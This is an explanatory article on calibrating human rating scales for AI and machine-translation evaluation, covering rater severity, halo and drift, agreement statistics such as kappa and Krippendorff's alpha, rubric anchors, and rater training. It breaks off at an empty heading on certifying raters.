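# Calibrating human rating scales dimension by dimension and controlling rater drift

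## Ratings on several dimensions and the ways raters distort them

In AI evaluation, people often use a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5, to rate the quality of a system's output, which may be a text or the recorded session of an AI agent. Raters commonly give each output several scores, one per dimension, such as factuality, relevance, fluency or safety. Different raters use the numbers differently, and the same rater may use them differently over time. Calibration means finding these differences and removing them from the scores. It has to be done separately for each dimension, because a rater who is harsh about facts may be lenient about style. Most of the methods come from educational measurement, the field that studies examinations. In *Rater effects*, Eckes (2017) traces concern about such differences back to F. Y. Edgeworth, who wrote in 1890 about the "element of chance" in competitive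 examinations.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The answer is well written and on topic, but it says two weeks, and the usual advice is a few days at most. A rater might give it 5 for relevance, 5 for fluency, 2 for factuality and 3 for safety. The average is 3.75, which is high enough that someone who saw only that number could miss the mistake.

Developers use such scores to compare systems, train them and evaluate automatic judges, so a distortion in the scores affects all three. For a comparison in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four raters scored three variants of each small language model on safety and helpfulness. In training, the scores often go into a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements and whose predictions then steer the main system. Raters for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) were told to ignore safety when scoring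 helpfulness from 0 to 3, so a detailed answer could earn a high score even if it raised ethical concerns. Automatic judges are language models that grade other models' outputs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares each judge with human scores, first by correlation and then by agreement corrected for chance.

### Rater effects

A severe rater gives consistently lower scores than other raters or agreed benchmarks, and a lenient rater gives consistently higher ones. If three outputs deserve 3, 4 and 5, a rater who is one point severe gives them 2, 3 and 4. According to Eckes, specialists generally consider severity or leniency the most widespread and damaging rater effect. It can be much larger than the differences an evaluation is meant to measure. In Sadab and Sakhawat's *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three fluent Bangla speakers scored the emoji summaries that eight language models produced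 for the same 290 sentences. The raters' averages on a five-point scale were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, found that professional translators still applied a five-point scale very differently after instruction and training.

Centrality is the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. Outputs that deserve 1, 3 and 5 get 2, 3 and 4. The rater's average is still 3, so checking averages won't reveal the problem, but good and bad systems end up with scores that are too close together. Extremity is the opposite habit. It turns 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 3 and 5, which exaggerates the differences.

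Halo occurs when one impression influences a rater's scores on several dimensions. A rater who likes the prose of the rice answer might give it 4 for factuality and 5 for safety when it deserves 2 and 3. Scores can also correlate without halo, since wrong advice about food is often unsafe. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore counts as halo only the correlation among a rater's sub-scores that real differences in ability don't explain.

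Random inconsistency shifts a rater's scores in no consistent direction. A rater might give the same output a 3 in the morning, a 4 after lunch and a 3 the next day. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) attribute this inconsistency to passing circumstances such as fatigue, distraction or a noisy room.

Rater drift is a change over time in a rater's severity, accuracy or use of the scale. If a rater averages 3.6 on a set of outputs in January and 3.2 on the same set in June, the rater has become more severe by 0.4 points. In a live product the outputs change too, so someone who sees only the monthly averages may conclude that the product got worse.

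### What averaging can and cannot remove

Chew and colleagues write an observed label as the true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendency of the rater, and situational noise. Averaging a rater's scores reduces the noise but not the stable tendency. Suppose a rater is 0.4 points too severe and also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. Over 16 independent ratings, the noise in the average falls to 0.8/√16, or 0.2, and over 64 it falls to 0.1. The average is still 0.4 points too severe, but its narrow margin of error makes it look trustworthy.

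Automatic judges show the same thing especially clearly because researchers can have them score an essay repeatedly. Sunkavalli had twelve language models score student essays at least three times each. Repetition made a model's scores more stable but no closer to the human scores.

Using more raters reduces the effect of severity, provided that their errors differ in direction. If severity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average severity of a random panel of three varies with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Adding raters does not remove a habit that they all share.

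### How uneven assignments reverse a ranking

Severity does most harm when it lines up with the systems under comparison. Take system A, whose outputs have a true average quality of 3.6, and system B at 3.4. Two raters split the work. One scores everything 0.4 too low and the other everything 0.4 too high. The severe rater scores 80% of A's outputs, and the lenient rater scores 80% of B's. Then the averages are

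A: 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 3.36

B: 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.64

B now leads by 0.28, although A is better by 0.20. A bigger sample in the same proportions would only make the wrong order look more certain. With these numbers, the ranking flips once each rater scores more than 62.5% of "their" system's outputs, so even a split less lopsided than 80 to 20 can reverse it. If each rater scores half of each system's outputs, the two errors cancel and the averages return to 3.6 and 3.4.

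An uneven split can arise unintentionally, when one team rates last month's system and another rates this month's, or when fast raters pick up whatever is next in the queue. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on four dimensions. On raw averages, T5 led the other models. After the researchers adjusted the scores with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates output quality and rater severity together, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of T5 and of the human-written summaries. Severe raters had scored one of the two. The reordering is only suggestive, because the researchers fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, and separate fits need not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept.

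The evidence on how to assign items to raters is firmer. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators and used them to simulate many small studies. For pairs of studies with the same design, they counted how often every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in the other. Giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled that figure for English–German, compared with unrestricted assignment. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also assigns all translations of a document to the same three annotators. Similarly, in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, each automatic judge scored the same set of outputs. A stricter judge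 gave lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order.

That works when raters differ in strictness but broadly agree on which system is better. In the emoji experiment, the raters disagreed about which system was better. All three scored every output, so uneven assignment cannot explain why the top system changed in two of the three cases when Sadab and Sakhawat left one rater out. Claude 3 Haiku finished first with one pair of raters and last with another. An ordinary test over items found 19 of the 28 pairwise differences between systems significant, but a test that treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population found none. Only adding raters reduces the variance that comes from their disagreement about systems, so no number of extra sentences would make a three-person ranking reliable. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters.

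Riley and colleagues recommend almost the reverse for a fixed budget, which is to collect one rating per item and rate as many items as possible. The two results are compatible because the raters in the two studies differed in how much they agreed about the systems. Pairs of Riley's translators ranked the systems in much the same order over all the documents they shared, with average rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese. For the three emoji raters, the figures were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. It is therefore useful to measure how far raters agree about the systems before deciding whether to spend the budget on more items or more raters. Even with better raters, the order of closely scored systems can easily change. On the leaderboard in *Whose Gold?* (2026), any two models less than about 4.3 percentage points apart have at least a 5% chance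 of swapping ranks when the annotator pool changes.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. It doesn't correct for chance, so two raters who give almost every output a 5 will have high percent agreement even if they don't read the outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

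Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each gave each score as often as they actually did, but assigned the scores at random. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) works through a veterinary case in which two examiners examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding.

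| | Examiner 2: fit | Examiner 2: unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: fit | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: unfit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 dogs, or 88.3%. By chance, they would both choose "fit" in 58/60 × 53/60 of cases and "unfit" in 2/60 × 7/60, for a total chance agreement of 85.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or about 0.18, which is poor by most conventions. The researchers then changed the table so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "fit" and 26 "unfit", leaving the seven disagreements as they were. Percent agreement stayed at 88.3%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

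On scales with more than two points, evaluators usually use weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a difference of one point counts a sixteenth as much as a difference of four. Krippendorff's alpha rests on a similar idea and equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) lists its practical advantages, which are that it can handle missing ratings, more than two raters and different kinds of scale. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values point to systematic disagreement.

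The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. The version for absolute agreement counts differences in rater severity as error. Pearson correlation is unaffected by them, which is how one pair of emoji raters could have a correlation of 0.17 and a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.11. There are also separate versions for a single rating and for the average of a panel. Sadab and Sakhawat report 0.116 for a single emoji rating and 0.282 for the average of all three raters. The increase comes entirely from averaging three ratings. A reader who saw only the panel figure would think the individual raters were more consistent than they were.

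Current AI systems produce a lot of good outputs, so skewed scores are common in AI evaluation, and the skew lowers kappa on five-point scales just as it did for the dogs. For *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two experts in tax law rated a language model's summaries of Italian court decisions. Their scores for the form of the summaries matched 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. The published averages show that, of 28 summaries, one expert gave a 4 to four and the other gave a 4 to two different ones, while all their other scores were 5s. Gwet's AC2, whose estimate of chance agreement is much less sensitive to skew, was 0.98.

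Both numbers are correct. The experts agreed that the summaries were good, but their scores contain almost no information about whether they would agree on a bad one. This matters most in safety ratings, where the purpose is to catch the rare unsafe output. Kowalska and colleagues suggest calculating agreement separately for each category. For the dogs in their study, it was 94% on "fit" and 22% on "unfit". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected coefficients for the same reason. Even a moderate skew can make kappa misleading. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this starts once one category holds more than about 60% of the cases.

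Raters can agree closely on a well-balanced set of outputs and still share the wrong standard. Two people who mistake confident prose for accuracy will both give the rice answer a 5 for factuality. One of the emoji raters raised the score by about a third of a point for every extra emoji. Three such raters would have agreed closely, largely because they were all rewarding length. Eckes therefore separates two frames of reference. In the internal frame, analysts compare a rater with other raters; in the external frame, they compare a rater with benchmark scores that experts have usually settled by discussion. Agreement coefficients within a panel use the internal frame. They also describe the group as a whole, so a low value does not identify which rater differs from the others.

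Benchmark scores are also human judgments, and how closely raters agree on them depends partly on who wrote the scoring rules. The two tax lawyers drafted their guidelines together, over two practice rounds of ten judgments each, before they rated anything for the record. Their near-unanimity shows that two people can apply a standard they built jointly. It doesn't show whether a third lawyer, working from the written guidelines alone, would have given the same scores. That question is more relevant to most AI evaluations, where the hired raters had no part in writing the scale.

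## Defining each dimension and its scale points

Hired raters know a scale only through its instructions. For each dimension, the instructions have to specify what counts toward it, how many points the scale has, what each point means, and what to do with an output that seems to fall between two points. An anchor is a description or example that fixes the meaning of a point.

The same dimension name can mean different things in different rubrics. OpenAI's instructions for rating summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) define a coherent summary as one that is easy to understand and free of English errors. In a rubric for AI judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), coherence means that the sentences build on one another. A summary made of clear, correct sentences in an odd order could score much higher on OpenAI's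 scale than on the AI judges' scale. Readers often can't detect such a difference. Schoch, Yang and Ji found in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (2020) that only eight of 51 human evaluations of generated text reported the wording of their questions.

Raters also need to know what to ignore. Raters for *Omnilingual MT* (2026) judged only whether a translation kept the meaning of the original, and the researchers sometimes had to stress that style didn't count. When OpenAI moved from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles, it told raters to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences ran. The human-written news summaries had begun as bullet points and would otherwise have lost points for their format.

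### OpenAI's seven-point rubrics

OpenAI's raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The anchors for the three specific dimensions, slightly shortened, were:

| Score | Coherence | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Perfectly clear | No incorrect statements or misleading implications | All the important information |
| 5 | (no anchor) | Any unsupported or contradictory statement, however small | (no anchor) |
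| 4 | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand | At least one substantial unsupported or contradictory statement | At least one important piece of information missing |
| 1 | Impossible to understand | Completely wrong or made up | Nothing relevant to the post |

A single factual error, such as putting a fire on Monday when the article says Tuesday, limits a summary's accuracy score to 5, even if everything else is right. The rater still has to decide whether the error is "substantial", which separates a 4 from a 5. The rubric has no anchor for 6, and OpenAI referred confused raters to a list of frequently asked questions. Going by the other anchors, a 6 would suit a summary whose statements are all supported but which gives a slightly misleading impression.

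Coherence has no such rule, so two raters can stumble over the same awkward sentence and give the summary a 4 and a 6 without either breaking an instruction. Words of degree such as "a bit hard" leave more to the rater's judgment than a cap does. Coverage is somewhere in between, because raters can point to a missing piece of information but may disagree about whether it was important.

Agreement between raters fits this reading. For the 371 news summaries that at least two people scored, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage and 0.31 for coherence. But the dimensions differ in more than their wording, and most raters gave so many 7s that kappa is hard to interpret, so these figures don't test the wording.

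The accuracy scores also show a side effect of the cap. Pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, differed by one point only 8.9% of the time, and differed by two or more points 22.6% of the time. The cap would produce this pattern whenever one rater noticed a small invented detail and the other missed it, since the first could give at most a 5 and the second might give a 7. In that case, the rater who looks severe may be checking more carefully.

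Anchoring every point doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) has a five-point scale for a summary's factual consistency with its source, with a description for each score:

| Score | Factual consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 | Everything matches the source |
| 4 | Only negligible inaccuracies |
| 3 | A few minor errors |
| 2 | Several inconsistencies |
| 1 | Major errors or inventions |

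A long summary with one major error and no others is hard to score, because the seriousness of the error suggests a 1 but the number of errors suggests a 3 or 4. A boundary rule such as "score the worst error, however good the rest is" would settle it. Evaluators usually discover that they need such rules by trying the scale out. OpenAI's researchers first scored a small set of summaries themselves, then wrote the instructions and had a few raters try them before bringing in the other raters.

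OpenAI also gave raters several Reddit summaries with scores and explanations. Examples can make a phrase like "a bit hard to understand" more concrete, but they can also bias the comparison. Schoch and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher who unintentionally picks examples that resemble the output of their own system, so that raters come to treat that style as the standard. Choosing examples from several systems is an easy precaution.

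### Factuality, relevance, fluency and safety

To rate **factuality**, the rater first has to know what to check against. For a summary, this is usually the source, so a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake can get full marks. The chatbot's answer about cooked rice has no source, so the rater has to look up how long cooked rice keeps.

Whether a claim is supported is mostly a yes/no question, so an evaluator can split an output into claims, have raters check each one, and report the share that is correct. This leaves less room for personal standards than a score from 1 to 5, but it treats all claims alike. If the rice answer makes ten claims and only the storage time is wrong, it scores 90%, even though that error could make somebody ill. Raters therefore also need to mark how serious each error is, which is a question of degree.

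**Relevance.** A summary's relevance depends largely on what it includes and leaves out. OpenAI's coverage scale penalises a summary for leaving out important information but not for including trivia, so a summary that copied the whole post could get a 7. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, fixed this with a definition under which everything in the summary should be important and nothing more important should be missing. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), for example, still uses the older definition in its prompt for collecting AI ratings of summaries.

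Yes/no questions can work here if someone lists the essential points beforehand. The person who writes the list decides what is important, and raters then check whether each point is present. For a chatbot, the first item could be whether the answer addresses the question at all. How much unnecessary material is too much is still a matter of degree.

**Fluency.** Raters can count grammatical errors, but a sentence can be free of errors and still be clumsy. On the fluency scale in *Information Satisfaction*, a 5 means flawless grammar and excellent writing, a 4 means minor problems, and a 3 means occasional errors. A 2 means frequent problems that "hinder readability", and a 1 means many errors and poor writing. A summary with many errors that make it hard to read fits both of the lowest scores. The scale also doesn't account for length, so raters must decide whether three errors are "occasional"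 in a single sentence or a full page. Yes/no questions can catch particular faults, such as a sentence the rater had to read twice, but they are a poor substitute for judging how well something reads.

**Safety.** A safety rater has to imagine what somebody might do with the output. Yes/no questions can establish whether there is a hazard. Could someone who followed this advice get hurt? Is a necessary warning missing? But an upset stomach and a fatal poisoning would both count as a yes. To separate them, an evaluator could add a scale for the worst plausible outcome:

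| Score | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Minor harm that passes without treatment |
| 2 | Harm that needs a doctor |
| 3 | Permanent injury or death |

This is only an illustration, but its points refer to events, which raters can agree on more easily than degrees of "unsafe". Raters would still have to judge what is plausible. The instructions should also state whether a refusal gets full marks for safety, and whether one false claim should lower both the factuality and safety scores, as it would for the rice answer.

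### How the WMT scales changed

WMT, an annual evaluation of machine translation that began as a workshop in 2006, has changed its scale repeatedly. In the early years, raters scored each translation from 1 to 5 on adequacy and on fluency. Adequacy was how much of the meaning survived, from "none" to "all". Fluency ran from "incomprehensible" through "non-native English" to "flawless English". The middle label describes a type of writer more than a level of quality, and a sentence can sound foreign and still be clear.

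Raters didn't agree well on either scale. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 2007, kappa between raters was 0.25 for fluency and 0.23 for adequacy. Even when the same person scored a translation twice, kappa was only 0.54 for fluency and 0.47 for adequacy. The organisers switched to asking raters which translation was better, but agreement was low on that question too, and a ranking doesn't show how much better one translation is.

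Graham and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was having to choose between two categories when neither fitted. They had crowd workers rate fluency on a slider from 0 to 100 and compared the results with a five-point scale. Converted to five categories, the raw slider scores were slightly less consistent. The gains came from using the slider scores to screen workers and standardise their ratings. The researchers hid repeated sentences and deliberately damaged copies among the ordinary ones, and kept only the workers who reliably scored the damaged copies lower. This raised kappa for repeated judgments by the same person by up to 0.101. With each worker's scores also standardised, agreement between people rose by up to 0.144. Only 13.1% of workers passed the stricter of two filters, so the experiment is better evidence for screening raters than for sliders.

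Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) that WMT's protocol has used a continuous scale since 2017. Without labels on the slider, annotators have no shared definition of a score such as 60. In 2022 the organisers added seven labelled marks for translations out of English, after preliminary tests suggested that the labels made scores more stable. Annotators still used the slider in very different ways.

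A score alone also doesn't show why the annotator chose it. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, experts mark each error in a translation with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. MQM is informative but expensive. Error Span Annotation, or ESA, is a cheaper compromise in which annotators mark errors as minor or major without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100. In 2025, WMT used ESA for all but two language pairs, for which it kept MQM. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expected ESA scores to be steadier than plain slider scores because annotators would have the errors fresh in mind.

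For 2026, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side but still score each one. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, also replaced the old anchors, which were single words such as "flawed" at 33 and "good" at 66 with a few words of explanation. Annotators now score in steps of 5, within five bands:

| Score | Meaning and style | Work still needed |
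|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Complete meaning, perfectly natural | Little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | Minor inaccuracies or awkwardness | Light proofreading |
| 45–60 | Main ideas, but noticeable errors or omissions | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Partial meaning, often unnatural | Major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Large parts wrong, missing or incoherent | Complete retranslation |

The last column is a good anchor for professional translators, who know from experience how much work a text needs. The guidelines also settle some boundary cases. For example, invented text is always a major error, and a translation into the wrong language gets a 0. But every band combines meaning with style, so an accurate but clumsy translation doesn't clearly fit any of them.

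Zouhar and colleagues first tested the new instructions with one translation on screen at a time. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. The stability of the system ranking hardly changed (0.964 before and 0.962 after), and annotators took about 11% longer per segment. The guidelines, the tutorial and the interface changed together, so it is unclear how much the anchors contributed.

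In a larger test, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the gap between annotators from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Annotators also marked fewer errors per segment, 1.5 instead of 1.9, although the researchers had expected that errors in one translation would help them find errors in another. Every system's average score rose, and the human translation went from 75.5 to 81.3, climbing from fifth place to third. It would be unwise, then, to treat scores from before and after such a change as being on the same scale.

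A related WMT task converts graded scores into a yes/no label. It counts a segment as error-free if annotators marked no errors and gave it at least 85 (WMT, 2026). So if a severe annotator finds nothing wrong with a translation but gives it an 80, it gets the label "contains errors".

WMT's move to a single score also makes it harder to calibrate dimensions separately. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the 2026 release contains 561,481 marked errors and that the category field is empty for all of them. These marks therefore can't be used to tell whether an annotator is strict about meaning or about style. RATE, a protocol that *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses for new English–Russian annotations, restores separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

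### Marking errors instead of giving scores

Marking errors lets annotators trace a disagreement over a score to a specific phrase. But annotators can miss errors, and one who reads more closely will give lower scores. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second pass helps.

They used news translations from 16 Chinese–English systems and 13 English–German systems, counting one human translation in each set as a system. Three professional translators and two automatic systems marked the errors in each document. One of the translators then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks from an automatic system. None of the translators knew where the marks they were revising had come from. The table shows what the revisers did, as a percentage of the earlier marks, first for Chinese–English and then for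 English–German.

| Source of the earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same translator | 81 / 83 | 8 / 6 | 11 / 10 | 30 / 41 |
| Another translator | 62 / 67 | 13 / 12 | 25 / 21 | 59 / 55 |
| Automatic system | 48 / 48 | 23 / 28 | 29 / 25 | 174 / 202 |

Even when revising their own work, translators added far more error marks than they deleted, so missed errors were a large part of the problem. A second pass also increased agreement between independent groups of translators. For English–German, agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they were tied, was 0.572 between two first passes. It rose to 0.659 between two second passes, one by translators revising their own marks and the other by translators revising a colleague's. Agreement on the exact location and severity of errors rose from 0.324 to 0.394 on a scale where 1 is perfect,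 which is still low for professionals using detailed categories.

A second annotator might trust the first too readily, so the researchers planted false major-error marks in one document per language pair. Translators left 12.8% of them unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German, and one translator left 78.8%. Planting a few false marks is therefore a useful way to check anyone who revises existing marks. Starting from automatic marks also improved agreement with the revised human annotations in nearly every comparison, and it took slightly less time than starting from nothing. The automatic systems used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and current models would probably miss fewer errors.

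### Choosing the better of two outputs

In a pairwise comparison, the rater only has to pick the better output. A rater who is half a point too harsh on both outputs will still make the same choice, so severity largely cancels out, but differences in priorities still affect the result. Given the polished rice answer and a clumsy one with the right storage time, a rater who cares most about prose may pick the polished answer even though its storage advice is dangerous.

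OpenAI's instructions for comparing summaries listed six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Raters were to give more weight to qualities near the top, but the instructions gave no fixed rules for trading one off against another. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed.

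The winner can also depend on what annotators are asked. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the plain AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so one answer may have influenced the other, but the gap is large. Asking for a winner on each dimension is safer than asking which output is "better". A single score for overall quality has the same weakness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content had received scores across the entire scale.

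Comparisons also discard the size of the difference. A system that is slightly better most of the time but disastrous otherwise will win most comparisons, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, even though people may prefer its rival. A comparison also produces a winner when both outputs are bad.

### How averaging can reverse a preference

Scores record the size of a difference only roughly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging scores from a scale such as 1 to 5 can put two systems in the wrong order, even when every rater is consistent and regards the steps as equal. Rounding causes this error. Suppose a rater's true opinion of an output lies anywhere between 0 and 5, and the score is that number rounded up. System X always produces outputs worth 3.9, which get a 4. Half of system Y's outputs are worth 3.1 and get a 4, and half are worth 4.1 and get a 5. X's outputs are worth more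 on average (3.9 versus 3.6), but Y gets the higher average score (4.5 versus 4).

Under these assumptions, a reversal is possible only if the true averages are less than one point apart, as they often are when developers compare a system with a slightly improved version. The two systems' outputs must also fall differently around the boundaries between scores. If quality varies smoothly over several points, rounding affects both systems about equally, and a reversal is unlikely.

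Unequal steps are probably the more common problem. On OpenAI's accuracy scale, a trivial slip lowers the score by at least two points, from 7 to 5 at best, while a substantial falsehood may lower it by only one more. Suppose one system's summaries all contain a trivial slip and score 5. Half of another system's summaries are flawless and score 7, and the other half contain a substantial falsehood and score 4. The second system has the higher average, 5.5 to 5, although half its summaries are seriously wrong. Reporting the share of summaries at each score would reveal this.

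To test their criticism, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people judge stories written by humans and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected people to prefer each model's stories to those of the next smaller model, and to prefer human stories to the smallest model's but not significantly to the largest model's. Average scores on a five-point scale matched two of the five expectations. All five held when annotators read stories from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one system over the other. The expectations are assumptions, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with known quality.

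For tasks such as translation, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, which avoids the rounding. One rater could still score everything between 0 and 10 and another everything between 90 and 100, so they suggest showing raters a best and a worst possible output for each item to give everyone's scale the same ends. A translation usually has a recognisably correct version that can serve as the top, but stories and many of the questions people ask a chatbot don't.

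## Training and qualifying raters before scoring

Even a careful rubric leaves some decisions to the rater, and two people can read the same anchor differently without noticing. Evaluators therefore often have raters practise on outputs with agreed scores, then test them on new ones. Discovering at this stage that half the panel has misread the factuality scale wastes much less work than discovering it after 10,000 ratings.

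### A calibration round

A few experts begin each round by scoring perhaps 60 outputs from several systems. They work alone at first, then compare scores, settle their differences and write down a reason for every agreed score. For the rice answer, the note on factuality might be "2, because the storage time is wrong and that was the question". The experts should go over the outputs twice. When Riley's professional translators revised their own work, they found many errors they had missed the first time.

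The experts set aside 40 outputs for a test and use the other 20 for practice. Both sets need good and bad examples of every dimension. Raters score the practice outputs without seeing the experts' scores or each other's. Suppose these are the scores for the rice answer:

| | Relevance | Fluency | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
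| Rater C | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The group then discusses one dimension at a time, covering all the practice outputs for factuality before moving on to safety. This makes it easier to see when a rater is consistently harsh on one dimension. Raters give their reasons before the leader reveals the experts' score, so that nobody can just adopt it. Rater B explains that nine of the answer's ten claims are correct. Rater C explains that they gave a 1 for safety because any false advice about food seemed dangerous.

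Rater B's argument is reasonable unless the rubric says that the worst error decides the score. More practice won't settle a disagreement like this without a new rule. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) describe a similar case, in which two English teachers disagreed about the grammar of a story containing slang. One marked it down as incorrect, and the other accepted it because it suited the writing prompt.

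After the discussion, the evaluators amend the rubric, and the experts rescore any outputs that the new rules affect, including those in the test set. If several raters independently disagreed with a score the experts had agreed on, the experts should also reconsider that score. Each rater then independently scores the test set, which contains none of the practice outputs because reusing them would mostly test memory.

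### A pass mark for each dimension

A rater can meet an overall pass mark and still be weak on one dimension. The table below shows one rater's results on a 40-output test with five-point scales. An illustrative pass rule is in brackets.

| Dimension | Exact matches with experts | Misses by two or more points | Average difference from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 33 (at least 30) | 1 (at most 1) | −0.05 (within 0.20) |
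| Relevance | 29 (at least 28) | 1 (at most 2) | +0.10 (within 0.25) |
| Fluency | 24 (at least 26) | 1 (at most 2) | −0.43 (within 0.25) |
| Safety | 34 (at least 30) | 0 (none allowed) | +0.05 (within 0.20) |

The rater matched the experts on 120 of 160 scores, or 75%, and would pass an overall mark of 70%. But the rater fails on fluency, where all 16 mismatched scores were too low. A sensible next step would be more fluency practice and a new fluency test. Meanwhile, the rater can score the other three dimensions.

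The average difference shows whether a rater is severe or inconsistent. A rater with 24 exact matches, eight scores a point too high and eight a point too low would be inconsistent, with an average difference of zero. The rater in the table is severe, which is easier to correct because analysts can adjust for a steady difference afterwards.

The pass marks should depend on how well experts can do the task. If an expert who did not help set the agreed scores matches only 70% of them on fluency, it makes little sense to require 80% from a new rater. A test for safety raters also needs far more unsafe outputs than they will see in ordinary work, or someone who gives every output a 5 could pass.

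### Frame-of-reference training

Calibration rounds closely resemble frame-of-reference training, which psychologists proposed in 1981 for people who rate employees' performance. An older method, rater error training, warned raters about halo, leniency and other errors. It made those patterns less common but barely improved accuracy. For example, a manager who has learned to distrust high scores may give a 3 to somebody who deserves a 5.

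Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what good and bad performance look like on each dimension. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, the trainer reads out the definitions and anchors and describes behaviour at different levels. The trainees watch a video of someone who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, rate the performance, and compare their scores on a whiteboard. The trainer then explains what the scores should have been. A mixed performance works well because trainees who rely on a general impression will get some dimensions wrong.

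*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed the research on both methods and two others. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The improvement varied with how researchers measured accuracy, and appeared to be largest for differential accuracy (how closely a rater's scores on each dimension follow the correct scores from one person to the next) and behavioural accuracy (which concerns what the rater observed).

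Differential accuracy is based on correlation, which ignores severity. Evidence that training helps raters tell strong performances from weak ones is therefore weaker evidence that it makes them equally strict. An evaluator who needs comparable scores from different raters should also check the average difference in their scores.

The training also doesn't help in every setting. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect on the assessment tools, although a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

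### How testing programmes certify raters

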